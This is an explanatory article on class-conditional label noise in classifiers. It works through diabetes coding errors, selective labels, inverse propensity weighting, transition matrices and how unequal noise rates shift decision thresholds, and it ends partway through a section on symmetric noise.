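# Class-conditional label noise, and when inverse propensity weighting is needed instead

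## What can go wrong with a label, and the terms needed

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. It learns from examples that are already labelled, such as emails marked as spam or X-rays marked as showing a fracture. People, instruments and paperwork produce those labels, and some of them are wrong. Researchers call these errors label noise. *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014) traces them to four sources: labellers with too little information, labelling mistakes, classes that are partly a matter of judgement, and slips in data entry or transmission. It matters how the errors arise because a correction that suits one kind may be useless against another.

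After every stay in a Spanish hospital, trained coders who never saw the patient assign diagnosis codes from the discharge summary. Suppose someone trains a classifier for type 2 diabetes with the diabetes code as the label. Gómez-Coronado-Martín, Chacón-García and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network*, measured how reliable that code was across 4.7 million adult discharges between 2016 and 2025. Reviewers who did not know whether the code was present checked a sample of health records against standard laboratory criteria. Of 787 admissions with the code, 38 failed the criteria. Some of those patients had high blood sugar during steroid treatment or acute illness, and others had prediabetes. Of 781 admissions without the code, 51 met the criteria.

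Across the whole network, an estimated 79.3% of admissions with diabetes carried the code, as did 1.5% of admissions without it. Under the strict reference standard, seven patients on glucose-lowering drugs counted as coding errors because their files had no qualifying laboratory value. Still, a simple count of codes would be too low. The code appears on 19.5% of Madrid's discharges, while the estimated share with diabetes is 23.2%. Frénay and Kabán's *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* describes this kind of harm to estimates of disease incidence.

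### Three faults

The Madrid data contain *flipped labels* in both directions. About 226,000 admissions with diabetes lacked the diabetes code, while roughly 53,000 without diabetes had it.

At its extreme, that imbalance produces a different fault, the *unmarked positive*. A positive mark is reliable, but the absence of a mark means little, because the unmarked cases include both true negatives and unrecorded positives. Data of this kind are called positive-unlabelled data. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) could measure how often positives went unrecorded because UK Biobank, a British research cohort, tested participants' blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor saw a need. Among participants with values in the disease range, 19% had no record of diabetes, 32% no record of kidney disease and 62% no record of anaemia.

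The anaemia figure probably overstates the amount of missed disease, because one abnormal blood test is not a diagnosis. Of 452 anaemia-range participants who still had no record at a repeat visit some years later, only 26% were still in the range. The omissions also had a pattern. Jeong and colleagues used factors such as age, sex and recent contact with a doctor to predict how likely each person with a diabetes-range value was to have a record. The share who had one rose from 20% in the bottom tenth of predicted likelihood to 98% in the top tenth. Part of this pattern reflects the care that follows a diagnosis, but a classifier trained on the records can still learn it, and so predict who gets diagnosed instead of who is ill. When the task was to choose which people without a record to test, models trained on records found 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range values than models trained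 on the blood tests. These figures are for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees.

An *absent label* is one that is visibly missing from the data. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied the prediction of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, from the electrocardiogram (ECG). Confirming the syndrome requires cardiac catheterization, an invasive procedure that doctors reserve for patients they already suspect of having it. In the emergency-department data, the label was whether the patient received a stent or bypass surgery after catheterization. It exists for 2,437 catheterized encounters and is absent for 65,854 others, in which the patient had neither catheterization nor a stress test. A missing label does not mean that the patient was healthy. Of the untested encounters,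 12.7% were followed by a major cardiac event or death within 30 days, though not every such event resulted from a missed coronary syndrome.

This situation is called *selective labels*, and it can arise without an invasive procedure. In *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), several intensive care outcomes are lab results, which are known only if a clinician ordered the test within the first 12 or 24 hours.

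Researchers often turn absent labels into unmarked positives themselves. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes the common practice of giving every untested patient a negative label. Many sepsis models do this automatically because they define sepsis using laboratory results, so a patient without results cannot meet the definition. Researchers label untested patients this way because a model trained only on tested patients may be valid only for the small fraction of people who get tested. However, the label column then no longer distinguishes "tested and healthy" from "never tested". Researchers can undo this only if they kept a separate record of who was tested.

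For any set of labels, we need to ask which fault is present, what its probability depends on, and which correction is therefore appropriate. Stating these questions precisely requires some notation.

### Notation, risk and the Bayes classifier

In the binary case the classes are +1 (positive) and −1 (negative).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Madrid records |
|---|---|---|
| X | The features: everything about a case that the classifier receives as input. A particular value is x. | For example age, sex and other diagnoses |
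| Y | The true class | Whether the patient has type 2 diabetes |
| Ỹ | The recorded label | Whether the discharge carries the code |
| η(x) | The clean class probability: the chance that a case with features x is truly positive | The share of such patients who have diabetes |
| η̃(x) | The noisy class probability: the chance that a case with features x carries a positive label | The share of such patients who have the code |
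| ρ₊ | The chance that a true positive carries a negative label | About 0.21 |
| ρ₋ | The chance that a true negative carries a positive label | About 0.015 |

In symbols, η(x) = P(Y = +1 | X = x) and ρ₊ = P(Ỹ = −1 | Y = +1), and the other two probabilities follow the same pattern. When the only errors are unmarked positives, ρ₋ = 0 and ρ₊ > 0. A label is absent when Ỹ has no value, and the relevant quantity is then the selection probability, the chance that the label is collected.

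The Madrid noise rates are averages over very different patients and hospitals. A single pair of rates fully describes the errors only if, within each true class, the chance of an error does not vary with the features. This condition defines class-conditional noise. If the chance does vary, the rates become functions of the features, ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x). In Madrid, the share of diabetes admissions that carried the code ranged from 70.8% in the largest hospitals to 87.0% in the group of small and specialised ones, but the samples were small enough that this spread could be chance.

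A *loss* puts a number on a prediction's error. The simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of a classifier f is its expected loss on clean data:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

With the 0–1 loss, the risk is the error rate. Replacing Y with Ỹ in the formula gives a different quantity, which *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls the disagreement rate. Diochnos also writes η for the noise rate, which is common in learning theory but can be confusing. A hospital that has only its codes can compute the disagreement rate but not the risk. In Madrid, a perfect diabetes detector would have zero risk but would still disagree with the code on about 6% of discharges.

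For cases with features x, predicting "positive" is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting "negative" is wrong with probability η(x). The better choice is therefore "positive" when η(x) is above 1/2 and "negative" when it is below. The classifier that follows this rule everywhere is the *Bayes classifier*, and no classifier that uses the same features has a lower error rate. It still makes mistakes, and its error rate, the Bayes error, is the average over all cases of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this standard expression.

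### Uncertainty without error

That leftover error remains even when every label is correct. Suppose that of every 100 patients with a certain age, weight and family history, 30 have diabetes. Then η(x) = 0.3, and a perfectly labelled data set contains 30 positives and 70 negatives with identical features. These features do not determine who has diabetes, though adding a blood test might. Noise here means labelling error on top of this inherent uncertainty.

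How certain a label is can depend on what the classifier sees. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, was built by searching the internet for each class name and shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels. Its labels can be treated as labels for the full-size pictures. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 shrunken test images, and their answers were less certain. A picture that was plainly a cat at full size can be ambiguous at 32 by 32, but "cat" is still the right label.

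Ushio and colleagues show why such votes should not be read directly as η(x). In a two-class version of the data, the Bayes error computed from the votes is higher than the test error of an existing image classifier. No classifier can beat the true Bayes error, so unless the classifier was lucky or overfit to the test images, the votes must overstate the uncertainty. Annotators add some errors of their own when they label tiny pictures.

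*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) defines inherent uncertainty as the probability that falls on classes other than the most likely one, and observes that most earlier theory sets it to zero. Diochnos's survey also does this, by treating the true class as a fixed function of the features. This assumption leaves out ambiguous cases, which are the first where noise changes the best prediction. Suppose a quarter of the true positives go unmarked and no true negative is marked positive. Where η(x) = 1, the noisy probability η̃(x) is 0.75, which is still above 1/2. Where η(x) = 0.6, η̃(x) is 0.45, so the best prediction of the label is negative even though the positive class is more likely.

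The recorded labels alone are not enough to separate the true class proportions from labeling errors. If 90% of the cases at some x are labeled positive, it may be that all of them are positive and a tenth are mislabeled, or that 90% are positive and every label is correct. A quantity is *identifiable* when the distribution of the observable data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Without further assumptions, η(x) is not identifiable from noisy labels.

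More information about the labelling can help. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labelling as a measurement and split its error into the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of each labeller, and momentary lapses, such as those due to tiredness. One of their examples of a difficult item is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which could mean that either the bird or the cage can talk. They also allow for tasks that have no single true class. For example, two people can disagree about whether a remark is hateful while each correctly reports their own judgement. Y then has no single value against which to measure a noise rate. This is much less of a problem for diabetes, which has laboratory thresholds.

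### Inverse propensity weighting

When labels are missing rather than wrong, the basic remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which counts each observed case 1/p times, where p is its chance of being observed, called its propensity. Suppose a clinic tests all of its 100 older patients and a random quarter of its 100 younger ones, and finds 30 positives among the older and 5 among the younger. The raw share of positives is 35 out of 125, or 28%. But each younger patient had a one in four chance of being tested, so each one tested counts as four. The corrected count is 30 + (5 × 4) = 50 positives among 200 patients, or 25%.

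The Madrid reviewers needed the same idea on a larger scale. They read 787 of 918,240 coded discharges and 781 of 3,783,969 uncoded ones, so each coded discharge in the sample stands for about 1,170 and each uncoded one for about 4,850. Without weights, 94% of diabetes admissions (749 of 800) appear to be coded, but weighting lowers the figure to about 78%. Gómez-Coronado-Martín and colleagues estimate 79.3% after also adjusting for hospital group, age and sex. They needed these adjustments because they had matched the uncoded sample to the coded one on age and sex, which gave older patients a better chance of review.

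The method works only if researchers know p or can estimate it, p is above zero for every group, and the observed members of each group resemble the unobserved ones. If p is zero for a group, it has no observed members to represent it. The researchers in Madrid knew p because they drew the sample, but clinicians in an emergency department decide whom to test without recording a probability, so p has to be estimated.

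Statisticians sort such gaps into three categories, which come from Donald Rubin's work on missing data. A value is *missing completely at random* if the chance of a gap is unrelated to anything about the case, as when a laboratory drops a tray of samples. It is *missing at random* if the chance depends only on recorded data, as in the clinic that tested by age. It is *missing not at random* if the chance still depends on the missing value among cases with the same recorded data. For a model given only the ECG, the coronary labels are missing not at random, since doctors also act on symptoms and blood tests that are directly relevant to the diagnosis.

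Frénay and Verleysen applied the three names to label errors. Their "noisy at random" means that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. The parallel with "missing at random" is loose, because the true class is not observed. Diochnos also counts random errors that depend on the features as "at random", and keeps "not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses. "Class-conditional" and "feature-dependent" are safer terms because each one names what the error depends on.

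## The class-conditional assumption

In Madrid, about 21% of admissions with diabetes lacked the diabetes code. Imagine that they were a random fifth of all admissions with diabetes, with the same spread of ages, other diagnoses and hospitals as the admissions that carried the code. Imagine too that the 1.5% of diabetes-free admissions that carried the code were a random sample of all diabetes-free admissions. The errors would then be class-conditional. In symbols:

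Ỹ ⊥ X | Y

The class-conditional assumption is that the recorded label Ỹ is independent of the features X given the true class Y, so P(Ỹ = −1 | Y = +1, X = x) equals ρ₊ and P(Ỹ = +1 | Y = −1, X = x) equals ρ₋ for every x. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) and *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) both call this condition standard.

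The class-conditional assumption fails if age, hospital or anything else in X would help predict which labels are wrong, even when every patient's true class is known.

### The line from η to η̃

Among cases with features x, a share η(x) are truly positive and the rest are truly negative. Positive labels can come from either group:

η̃(x) = P(Ỹ = +1 | Y = +1, X = x) · η(x) + P(Ỹ = +1 | Y = −1, X = x) · (1 − η(x))

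This much is true of any labels. Under the class-conditional assumption, the two probabilities on the right are the constants 1 − ρ₊ and ρ₋, so

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊)η(x) + ρ₋(1 − η(x)) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η(x) + ρ₋

The noisy probability is a linear function of the clean one. With the Madrid rates, the function is η̃ = 0.778η + 0.015, so the probability of carrying the code would range from 1.5% for patients who certainly do not have diabetes to 79.3% for patients who certainly do.

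The two rates must sum to less than 1 so that the slope, 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, is positive. If they sum to exactly 1, the line is flat and every case has the same chance of a positive label, so the labels carry no information about the class. If they sum to more than 1, the line slopes downwards, and the cases most likely to be positive are the least likely to have a positive label. Reversing every label would then bring the sum below 1. The requirement therefore amounts to knowing which way round the labels are, which cannot be determined from the noisy data alone.

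One of the rates may still exceed 1/2. Suppose a disease registry misses 70% of true cases and wrongly lists 10% of healthy people. Most people with the disease have the wrong label, but they are three times as likely as healthy people to be listed, so η̃ = 0.2η + 0.1 rises with η.

The slope can be negative even when the overall error rate is low. Frénay and Verleysen point out that the overall rate can be below 1/2 while a rare class almost never gets its correct label. If 5% of cases are positive, ρ₊ = 0.99 and ρ₋ = 0.02, then fewer than 7% of all labels are wrong. But the two rates sum to 1.01, so positive labels are more common among negatives (2%) than among positives (1%).

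### More than two classes

With several classes, let η_i(x) be the chance that a case with features x truly belongs to class i, and let the transition matrix T have entries T_ij = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i). The same argument gives

η̃_j(x) = Σ_i η_i(x) T_ij

or η̃(x) = Tᵀη(x) in matrix form. Each row of T sums to 1. In the binary case the rows are (1 − ρ₊, ρ₊) and (ρ₋, 1 − ρ₋), and the determinant of T is 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, the slope of the line. Some papers swap rows and columns. de Juan and colleagues, for example, put the true classes in the columns and write η̃ = Tη.

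They also assume that members of a class are more likely to receive that class's label than members of any other class are. With two classes, this is the same as ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1. With four or more, this assumption is not enough to recover η from η̃. Suppose four classes form a ring, and half of each class gets the right label while a quarter gets the label of each neighbouring class. A case equally likely to belong to class 1 or class 3 then receives each of the four labels with probability 1/4, and so does a case equally likely to belong to class 2 or class 4. Telling such cases apart also requires T to be invertible.

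T is easy to confuse with the reverse matrix, P(Y | Ỹ). In Madrid, 79% of admissions with diabetes carried the code, which is an entry of T, while about 94% of admissions with the code had diabetes, which is an entry of P(Y | Ỹ). Zhang and colleagues reserve the name "confusion matrix" for P(Y | Ỹ), though many people use it for T. Under the class-conditional assumption, T is the same for every group of patients, but P(Y | Ỹ) depends on how common the disease is in the group. In a group where only 5% have diabetes, the same T implies that 74% of coded patients have it.

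### Where the model came from

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, introduced a version with a single error rate. In their running example, a customs official searches every traveller for a while to learn what smugglers look like. A search sometimes misses a smuggler's contraband or finds contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's luggage. In the model, every search has the same probability of error, which must be below 1/2. Angluin and Laird thought this suited settings where a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, noisy one classifies them. It does not suit examples sent over a noisy line, where the features can change too. They proved that, with enough examples, the rule that disagrees least often with the noisy labels is close to the true rule. They also gave a small counterexample in which the error rate varies from case to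 case and a wrong rule fits the data better than the right one.

The two-rate version appeared ten years later as a step in a proof about co-training. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to recognise university course home pages from a few labelled pages and many unlabelled ones. Each page has two descriptions: the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it. In co-training, a classifier that reads one description supplies labels for a classifier that reads the other. Suppose the word "handouts" on a page serves as a rough positive label. If page words and link words are independent given the class, the rough label is also independent of the link words given the class, so its errors are class-conditional for the classifier that reads the links.

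Such labels can have a very high error rate in one direction. Course home pages made up 22% of Blum and Mitchell's collection. If "handouts" appeared on 5% of all pages, and 60% of those were course home pages, ρ₊ would be 0.86 and ρ₋ would be 0.03. Earlier results for noise with several rates required every rate to be below 1/2, so they do not cover this case. Blum and Mitchell proved that the two rates only need to sum to less than 1. Their proof adds noise to the labels until both classes have the same error rate. In the example, randomly changing about 46% of the negative labels to positive would give both classes an error rate of 0.47. This common rate is below 1/2 exactly when the original two rates sum to less than 1, and Angluin and Laird's model then applies.

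Blum and Mitchell found it somewhat plausible that the words on a page are independent of the words in links to it, since different people write them. But they added that their theorem could be a reason to doubt this, because it made learning from unlabelled pages look so easy.

Both earlier papers assumed that the features determine the true class, so that η(x) is always 0 or 1. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) let η(x) take any value between 0 and 1, and showed how to correct the loss functions that practical classifiers minimise.

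### Neighbouring noise models

Frénay and Verleysen call class-conditional noise "at random". Their other two categories are "completely at random", for errors that depend on nothing, and "not at random", for errors that also depend on the features. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) still uses these names and distinguishes them by a transition matrix T(x) that may vary from case to case. Noise is class-conditional when T(x) is the same for every case.

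Learning theorists have a finer set of models, which Diochnos compares.

| Model | What the chance of an error may depend on | Limit on the rates | Frénay and Verleysen's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Nothing | A single rate below 1/2 | Completely at random |
| Class-conditional noise | The true class | The two rates sum to less than 1 | At random |
| Constant-partition noise | Which of a fixed number of regions the case falls in, where a region can take in both features and class | Usually each region's rate is below 1/2 | Not at random, unless the regions are simply the classes |
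| Massart noise | The features | Every rate is at or below some bound that is itself below 1/2 | Not at random |
| Tsybakov noise | The features, often through closeness to the boundary between classes | Rates may approach 1/2, but only for a limited share of cases | Not at random |

Under the Tsybakov limit, the share of cases with an error rate of at least 1/2 − t is at most A·t^(α/(1−α)), for fixed constants A and α. With A = 1 and α = 1/2, at most 10% of cases can have an error rate of 40% or more, and at most 1% can have one of 49% or more.

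Neither class-conditional noise nor Massart noise is a special case of the other. The registry that misses 70% of true cases has class-conditional noise but exceeds Massart's limit, which requires error rates below 1/2. A process whose error rate varies from 10% to 30% within a class satisfies that limit but is not class-conditional. Class-conditional noise is also Massart noise when the features determine the true class and both class error rates are below 1/2. It is then also constant-partition noise, with one region per class.

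Jabbari, Holte and Zilles object in *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models* that even constant-partition noise is too crude, because its rates jump between regions when one would expect them to change gradually. In optical character recognition, for example, a character is more likely to be mislabeled the more it resembles another. They also describe a trade-off in which models that allow strong guarantees tend to be unrealistic and little can be proved under realistic ones. This helps explain why the class-conditional model has lasted. De Juan and colleagues also defend it on practical grounds, citing work in which methods based on it did well even though the noise may have varied from case to case.

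### Nondifferential misclassification in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have a related idea, nondifferential misclassification, and Frénay and Verleysen equate it with noise that does not depend on the features. The match is not exact. Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold (2020), in *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications*, spell out the condition. Let A be a patient's true exposure, such as taking statins after a heart attack. Let Y be the true outcome, such as a second heart attack within a year, let Z be the recorded outcome, and let L be a list of patient characteristics. Errors in the outcome are nondifferential when

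Z ⊥ A | Y, L

Here the recorded outcome is independent of the *exposure*, given the true outcome and the other characteristics, but it may still depend on those characteristics. Suppose that records miss more second heart attacks in older patients than in younger ones, but miss them equally often in statin users and non-users of the same age. These errors are nondifferential with respect to statins, but they are not class-conditional for a classifier that receives age as a feature. Class-conditional errors are always nondifferential, however, because if the recorded outcome is independent of A and L together given Y, it is also independent of A given Y and L.

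Epidemiologists also use the term "nondifferential" for errors in the exposure. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* calls misclassification of the exposure nondifferential when its error rates do not depend on the outcome. If the exposure is one of a classifier's inputs, these errors are noise in a feature, and the label may still be correct.

### Common misreadings

People often shorten "independent of the features given the true class" to "independent of the features", which means something else. Recorded labels had better depend on the features, or there would be nothing to learn from them. Errors usually depend on the features too. Under the class-conditional assumption, the share of wrong labels among cases with features x is

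ρ₊η(x) + ρ₋(1 − η(x))

which varies with x unless the two rates are equal. With the Madrid rates, it would be 2.5% among patients with a 5% chance of diabetes and 13% among patients with a 60% chance. An auditor who found five times as many coding errors in the high-risk group would have found nothing that contradicts the condition. Frénay and Verleysen themselves write that errors "at random" are "still independent of X", but that is true only within a true class.

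The condition also doesn't require errors in different cases to be independent of one another. Angluin and Laird make that a separate assumption, as do Natarajan and colleagues. Suppose a hospital shuffles its files and hands them out to clerks in batches, and one clerk's template enters "no diabetes" for every patient. Each file was equally likely to go to that clerk, so the chance of an error in any single file depends only on the true class. But the template affects a whole batch at once, so a thousand such labels give much less information about the error rate than a thousand labels with independent errors. Penning de Vries and colleagues use "independent" differently, to describe errors in the exposure and the outcome of the same patient.

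A third mistake is to treat an audit as confirmation that the noise is class-conditional. Auditors compare recorded labels with the truth and report an average error rate for each true class. These averages exist whether or not the error rate is constant within each class. If the chance of missing a positive is a function ρ₊(x), the audit estimates its mean over the true positives, E[ρ₊(X) | Y = +1], and the resulting table is the same as for class-conditional noise at that rate. For example, the noise generator in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) gives each image its own chance of a wrong label and makes these chances average to a chosen value.

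An audit can reveal a violation only if someone compares error rates across feature values within each true class. Even then, error rates that are equal in large and small hospitals could still differ between old and young patients. Without an audit, the recorded labels cannot reveal a violation at all, because any pattern in η̃ could arise from labels with no errors.

### Four hard cases

*Keying errors* are the best candidates for class-conditional noise. They are also common. Frénay and Verleysen cite estimates that about 5% of database entries are wrong when nobody takes special precautions. If a clerk hits the wrong key on 2% of records regardless of their content, the errors are completely at random. If one disease's code is easier to mistype than another's, the error rates differ between classes, but the class-conditional assumption still holds. It fails if clerks make more errors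 on longer records and the classifier receives the number of diagnoses as a feature.

A tired annotator may mislabel 2% of cases in the morning and 10% in the evening. If the cases come in random order, each has the same chance of being labelled in the evening, and the class-conditional assumption holds with an averaged rate. The errors cluster in time, but independence across cases is a separate assumption. The class-conditional assumption fails if the annotator always labels intensive care patients last and the features identify them. It also fails if the time of labelling is a feature.

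Blurred images break the condition for any classifier that sees the blur, since the blur is part of X and makes a labeling error more likely. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard example of labels whose accuracy depends on image quality or difficulty. The condition could still hold if the annotators worked from bad printouts while the classifier received the original files, and print quality was unrelated to what the images showed. So the same labels can satisfy the condition for one set of features and violate it for another. In the co-training example, the "handouts" label has class-conditional errors for a classifier that reads the links, but not for one that reads the page, because the presence of that word determines which labels are wrong within each class.

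A less obvious violation occurs when a class has *an easy and a hard subtype*. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes class-conditional noise as affecting all cases of a class alike, so whether noise is class-conditional depends on how the classes are defined. Suppose annotators sort pictures into dogs and wolves. Of the dogs, 70% are Labradors and 30% are huskies. Annotators mistake 5% of the Labradors and 45% of the huskies for wolves, but never mistake a wolf for a dog. Within each breed, the errors are random, so the noise would be class-conditional if the breeds were separate classes. It isn't for the merged class "dog", because the error rate depends on the breed, which is visible in the picture.

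An audit of these labels would find ρ₊ = 0.17 and ρ₋ = 0, which gives the line η̃ = 0.83η. Labradors are labeled "dog" 95% of the time, so solving for η gives them a 114% chance of being a dog. Huskies are labeled "dog" 55% of the time, which gives them a 66% chance, although all of them are dogs. Merging the breeds would do no harm if the classifier received only features with the same distribution in both, such as the animal's sex.

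## Symmetric and asymmetric noise

With two classes, class-conditional noise is *symmetric* when ρ₊ = ρ₋ and *asymmetric* when they differ. If the errors in Madrid's diabetes codes were class-conditional, they would be strongly asymmetric, with ρ₊ at about 21% and ρ₋ at about 1.5%. Class-conditional noise changes the best decision for some cases unless the two rates are equal.

With K classes, noise is symmetric, or *uniform*, when every wrong label is equally likely. Each diagonal entry of the transition matrix T is then 1 − ρ, and every other entry is ρ/(K − 1). Any other fixed T gives asymmetric noise. Three patterns are common in experiments that add errors to clean labels:

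| Pattern | Chance of the right label | Chance of each wrong label | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 1 − ρ | ρ/(K − 1) for every other class | Symmetric |
| Flips to the next class | 1 − ρ | ρ for the next class in a fixed circle, 0 for the rest | Asymmetric |
| Flips within pairs | 1 − ρ | ρ for the class's partner, 0 for the rest | Asymmetric |

Every class has the same total error rate in all three patterns. With more than two classes, "asymmetric" can therefore refer to which wrong labels examples receive, as well as how many errors there are. With two classes, the three patterns are the same.

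Papers use the term "asymmetric" differently. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) uses it for all class-conditional noise, while *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) lists symmetric, asymmetric and instance-dependent noise as three types. A stated noise rate may also differ from the fraction of labels that are wrong. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) describes one way to create symmetric noise, which is to replace each label, with probability p, by a random draw from all K classes. Some draws return the original label, so ρ is only p(K − 1)/K. With ten classes and p = 40%, 36% of the labels are wrong.

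*Drainage* (Taha, Montavon and Körber, 2025) describes the usual asymmetric benchmarks. In CIFAR-10, a fixed share of trucks are relabeled as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses and cats as dogs. Images from the other six classes keep their correct labels, so at a nominal rate of 40% only 16% of all labels are wrong. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups of five related classes, and labels in each class flip to the next class in its group.

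Asymmetric noise flips labels between classes that look alike, but the flips don't depend on the individual picture. The program that adds the errors picks which cats to mislabel at random, so a cat that resembles a dog is no more likely to be labeled "dog" than any other cat. T doesn't depend on x for either symmetric or asymmetric noise, so both are class-conditional.

### How unequal rates move the threshold

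Putting the Bayes classifier's threshold, η = 1/2, into the line from η to η̃ gives

η̃ = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2 + ρ₋ = (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2

The line slopes upwards, so η is above 1/2 exactly when η̃ is above this value. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, credit the formula to Natarajan and colleagues. The threshold stays at 1/2 only when the two rates are equal. (It also stays there if a shared rate below 1/2 varies from case to case, though such noise is no longer class-conditional.)

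Suppose ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1. The threshold on η̃ moves from 1/2 to (1 − 0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4. A case with η = 0.6 has η̃ = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.46, which is above 0.4, so the right prediction is "positive". A classifier that treats the noisy labels as clean keeps the threshold at 1/2 and predicts "negative". It makes the same mistake on every case with η between 1/2 and 2/3. With the Madrid rates, that range would be 50% to 62%.

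The noise in the disease registry from the previous section, with ρ₊ = 0.7 and ρ₋ = 0.1, would do far more damage. There η̃ never exceeds 0.3, so an uncorrected classifier, which uses a threshold of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.2, predicts "healthy" for everyone.

When both noise rates are below 1/2, only ambiguous cases can end up on the wrong side of 1/2. A shift that would matter a great deal in medicine can therefore go unnoticed in a collection of clear photographs.

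Symmetric noise does not change decisions made at a threshold of 1/2, but it distorts the probabilities. With ρ = 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74. This matters whenever one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a doctor wants to treat everyone with at least a 10% chance of disease, the threshold on η̃ should be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.26. Leaving it at 0.1 would mean treating everybody, because η̃ never falls below 0.2. Someone who knows the noise rates can move the threshold, and corrected loss functions build the same adjustment into training.

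### What survives unequal rates

Because η̃ rises with η, sorting cases by either one gives the same order. A clinic that can test only 500 people can choose the 500 with the highest η̃ without knowing the noise rates.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a classifier orders cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Let α be the share of positive labels that are wrong and β the share of negative labels that are wrong. Menon and colleagues show that, for any scoring rule,

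noisy AUC = (1 − α − β) × clean AUC + (α + β)/2

To see why, take one case with a positive label and one with a negative label. If exactly one label is wrong, both cases belong to the same class. Class-conditional errors are random within a class, so either case is equally likely to score higher. If both labels are wrong, the comparison is reversed. Pairs with one or two wrong labels pull the measured AUC towards 1/2, but they never change which of two classifiers has the higher AUC. In Madrid, α and β are each about 6%, so under class-conditional noise a true AUC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.85.

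The same formula holds for *balanced error*, the average of the error rates in the two classes. Menon and colleagues note that Blum and Mitchell had already shown this for class-conditional noise. With clean labels, predicting "positive" when η(x) exceeds the share of positive cases minimises balanced error. With noisy labels, predicting "positive" when η̃(x) exceeds the share of positive *labels* picks out the same cases. For example, if ρ₊ = 0.3, ρ₋ = 0.1 and 20% of cases are positive, then 22% of labels are positive, and a case at the clean threshold of η = 0.2 is also at the noisy threshold of η̃ = 0.22.

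This is convenient because anyone can count the positive labels. But the user may not want to minimise balanced error. If 20% of cases are positive, its best threshold is η = 0.2, which suits a problem where missing a positive is four times as bad as a false alarm. Noisy labels are also still less informative than clean ones, despite the invariance. In Menon and colleagues' bounds, noise multiplies the possible shortfall by 1/(1 − α − β).

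### Tipping points with many classes

With K classes and uniform flips, the noisy probability of class k is

η̃_k = (1 − Kρ/(K − 1)) η_k + ρ/(K − 1)

This probability rises with η_k as long as ρ is below (K − 1)/K, so the most likely class stays the most likely label. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, 2022) calls this limit the tipping point. It is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for 1,000. With ten classes and 80% noise, a picture that is plainly a cat still has a 20% chance of the label "cat" and only about a 9% chance of each other label.

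If all of a class's errors go to a single wrong class, the tipping point is 50%, however many classes there are. If they are spread evenly over s wrong classes, the tipping point is s/(s + 1).

The 50% figure is right for clear-cut cases, but in ambiguous cases the most likely label can become wrong at a lower noise rate. Suppose that 30% of each class flips to the next class, and a case has a 60% chance of belonging to class 1 and a 40% chance of belonging to class 2. It receives label 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and label 2 with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, so label 2 is the best prediction even though the case is more likely to belong to class 1.

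Oyen and colleagues also trained ResNet-32, a 32-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with class-dependent errors. With MixUp, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels, accuracy fell from 78% at 40% noise to 12% at 60% noise when errors went to one class, but only from 85% to 76% when they went to five. With ordinary training and errors going to one class, accuracy fell less sharply, but it was already down to 59% at 40% noise and reached 35% at 60%. The tipping points describe the Bayes classifier, and real networks can lose a lot of accuracy before reaching them.

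### Why symmetric noise can still do damage

The argument that symmetric noise is harmless assumes that the model can represent η̃ well enough. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves that with no restriction on the model, any *classification-calibrated* loss gives the right decisions in the limit of infinite data. A loss is classification-calibrated if the scores that minimise its expected value have the same signs as the Bayes classifier's predictions. With a restricted model, the decisions can be badly wrong.

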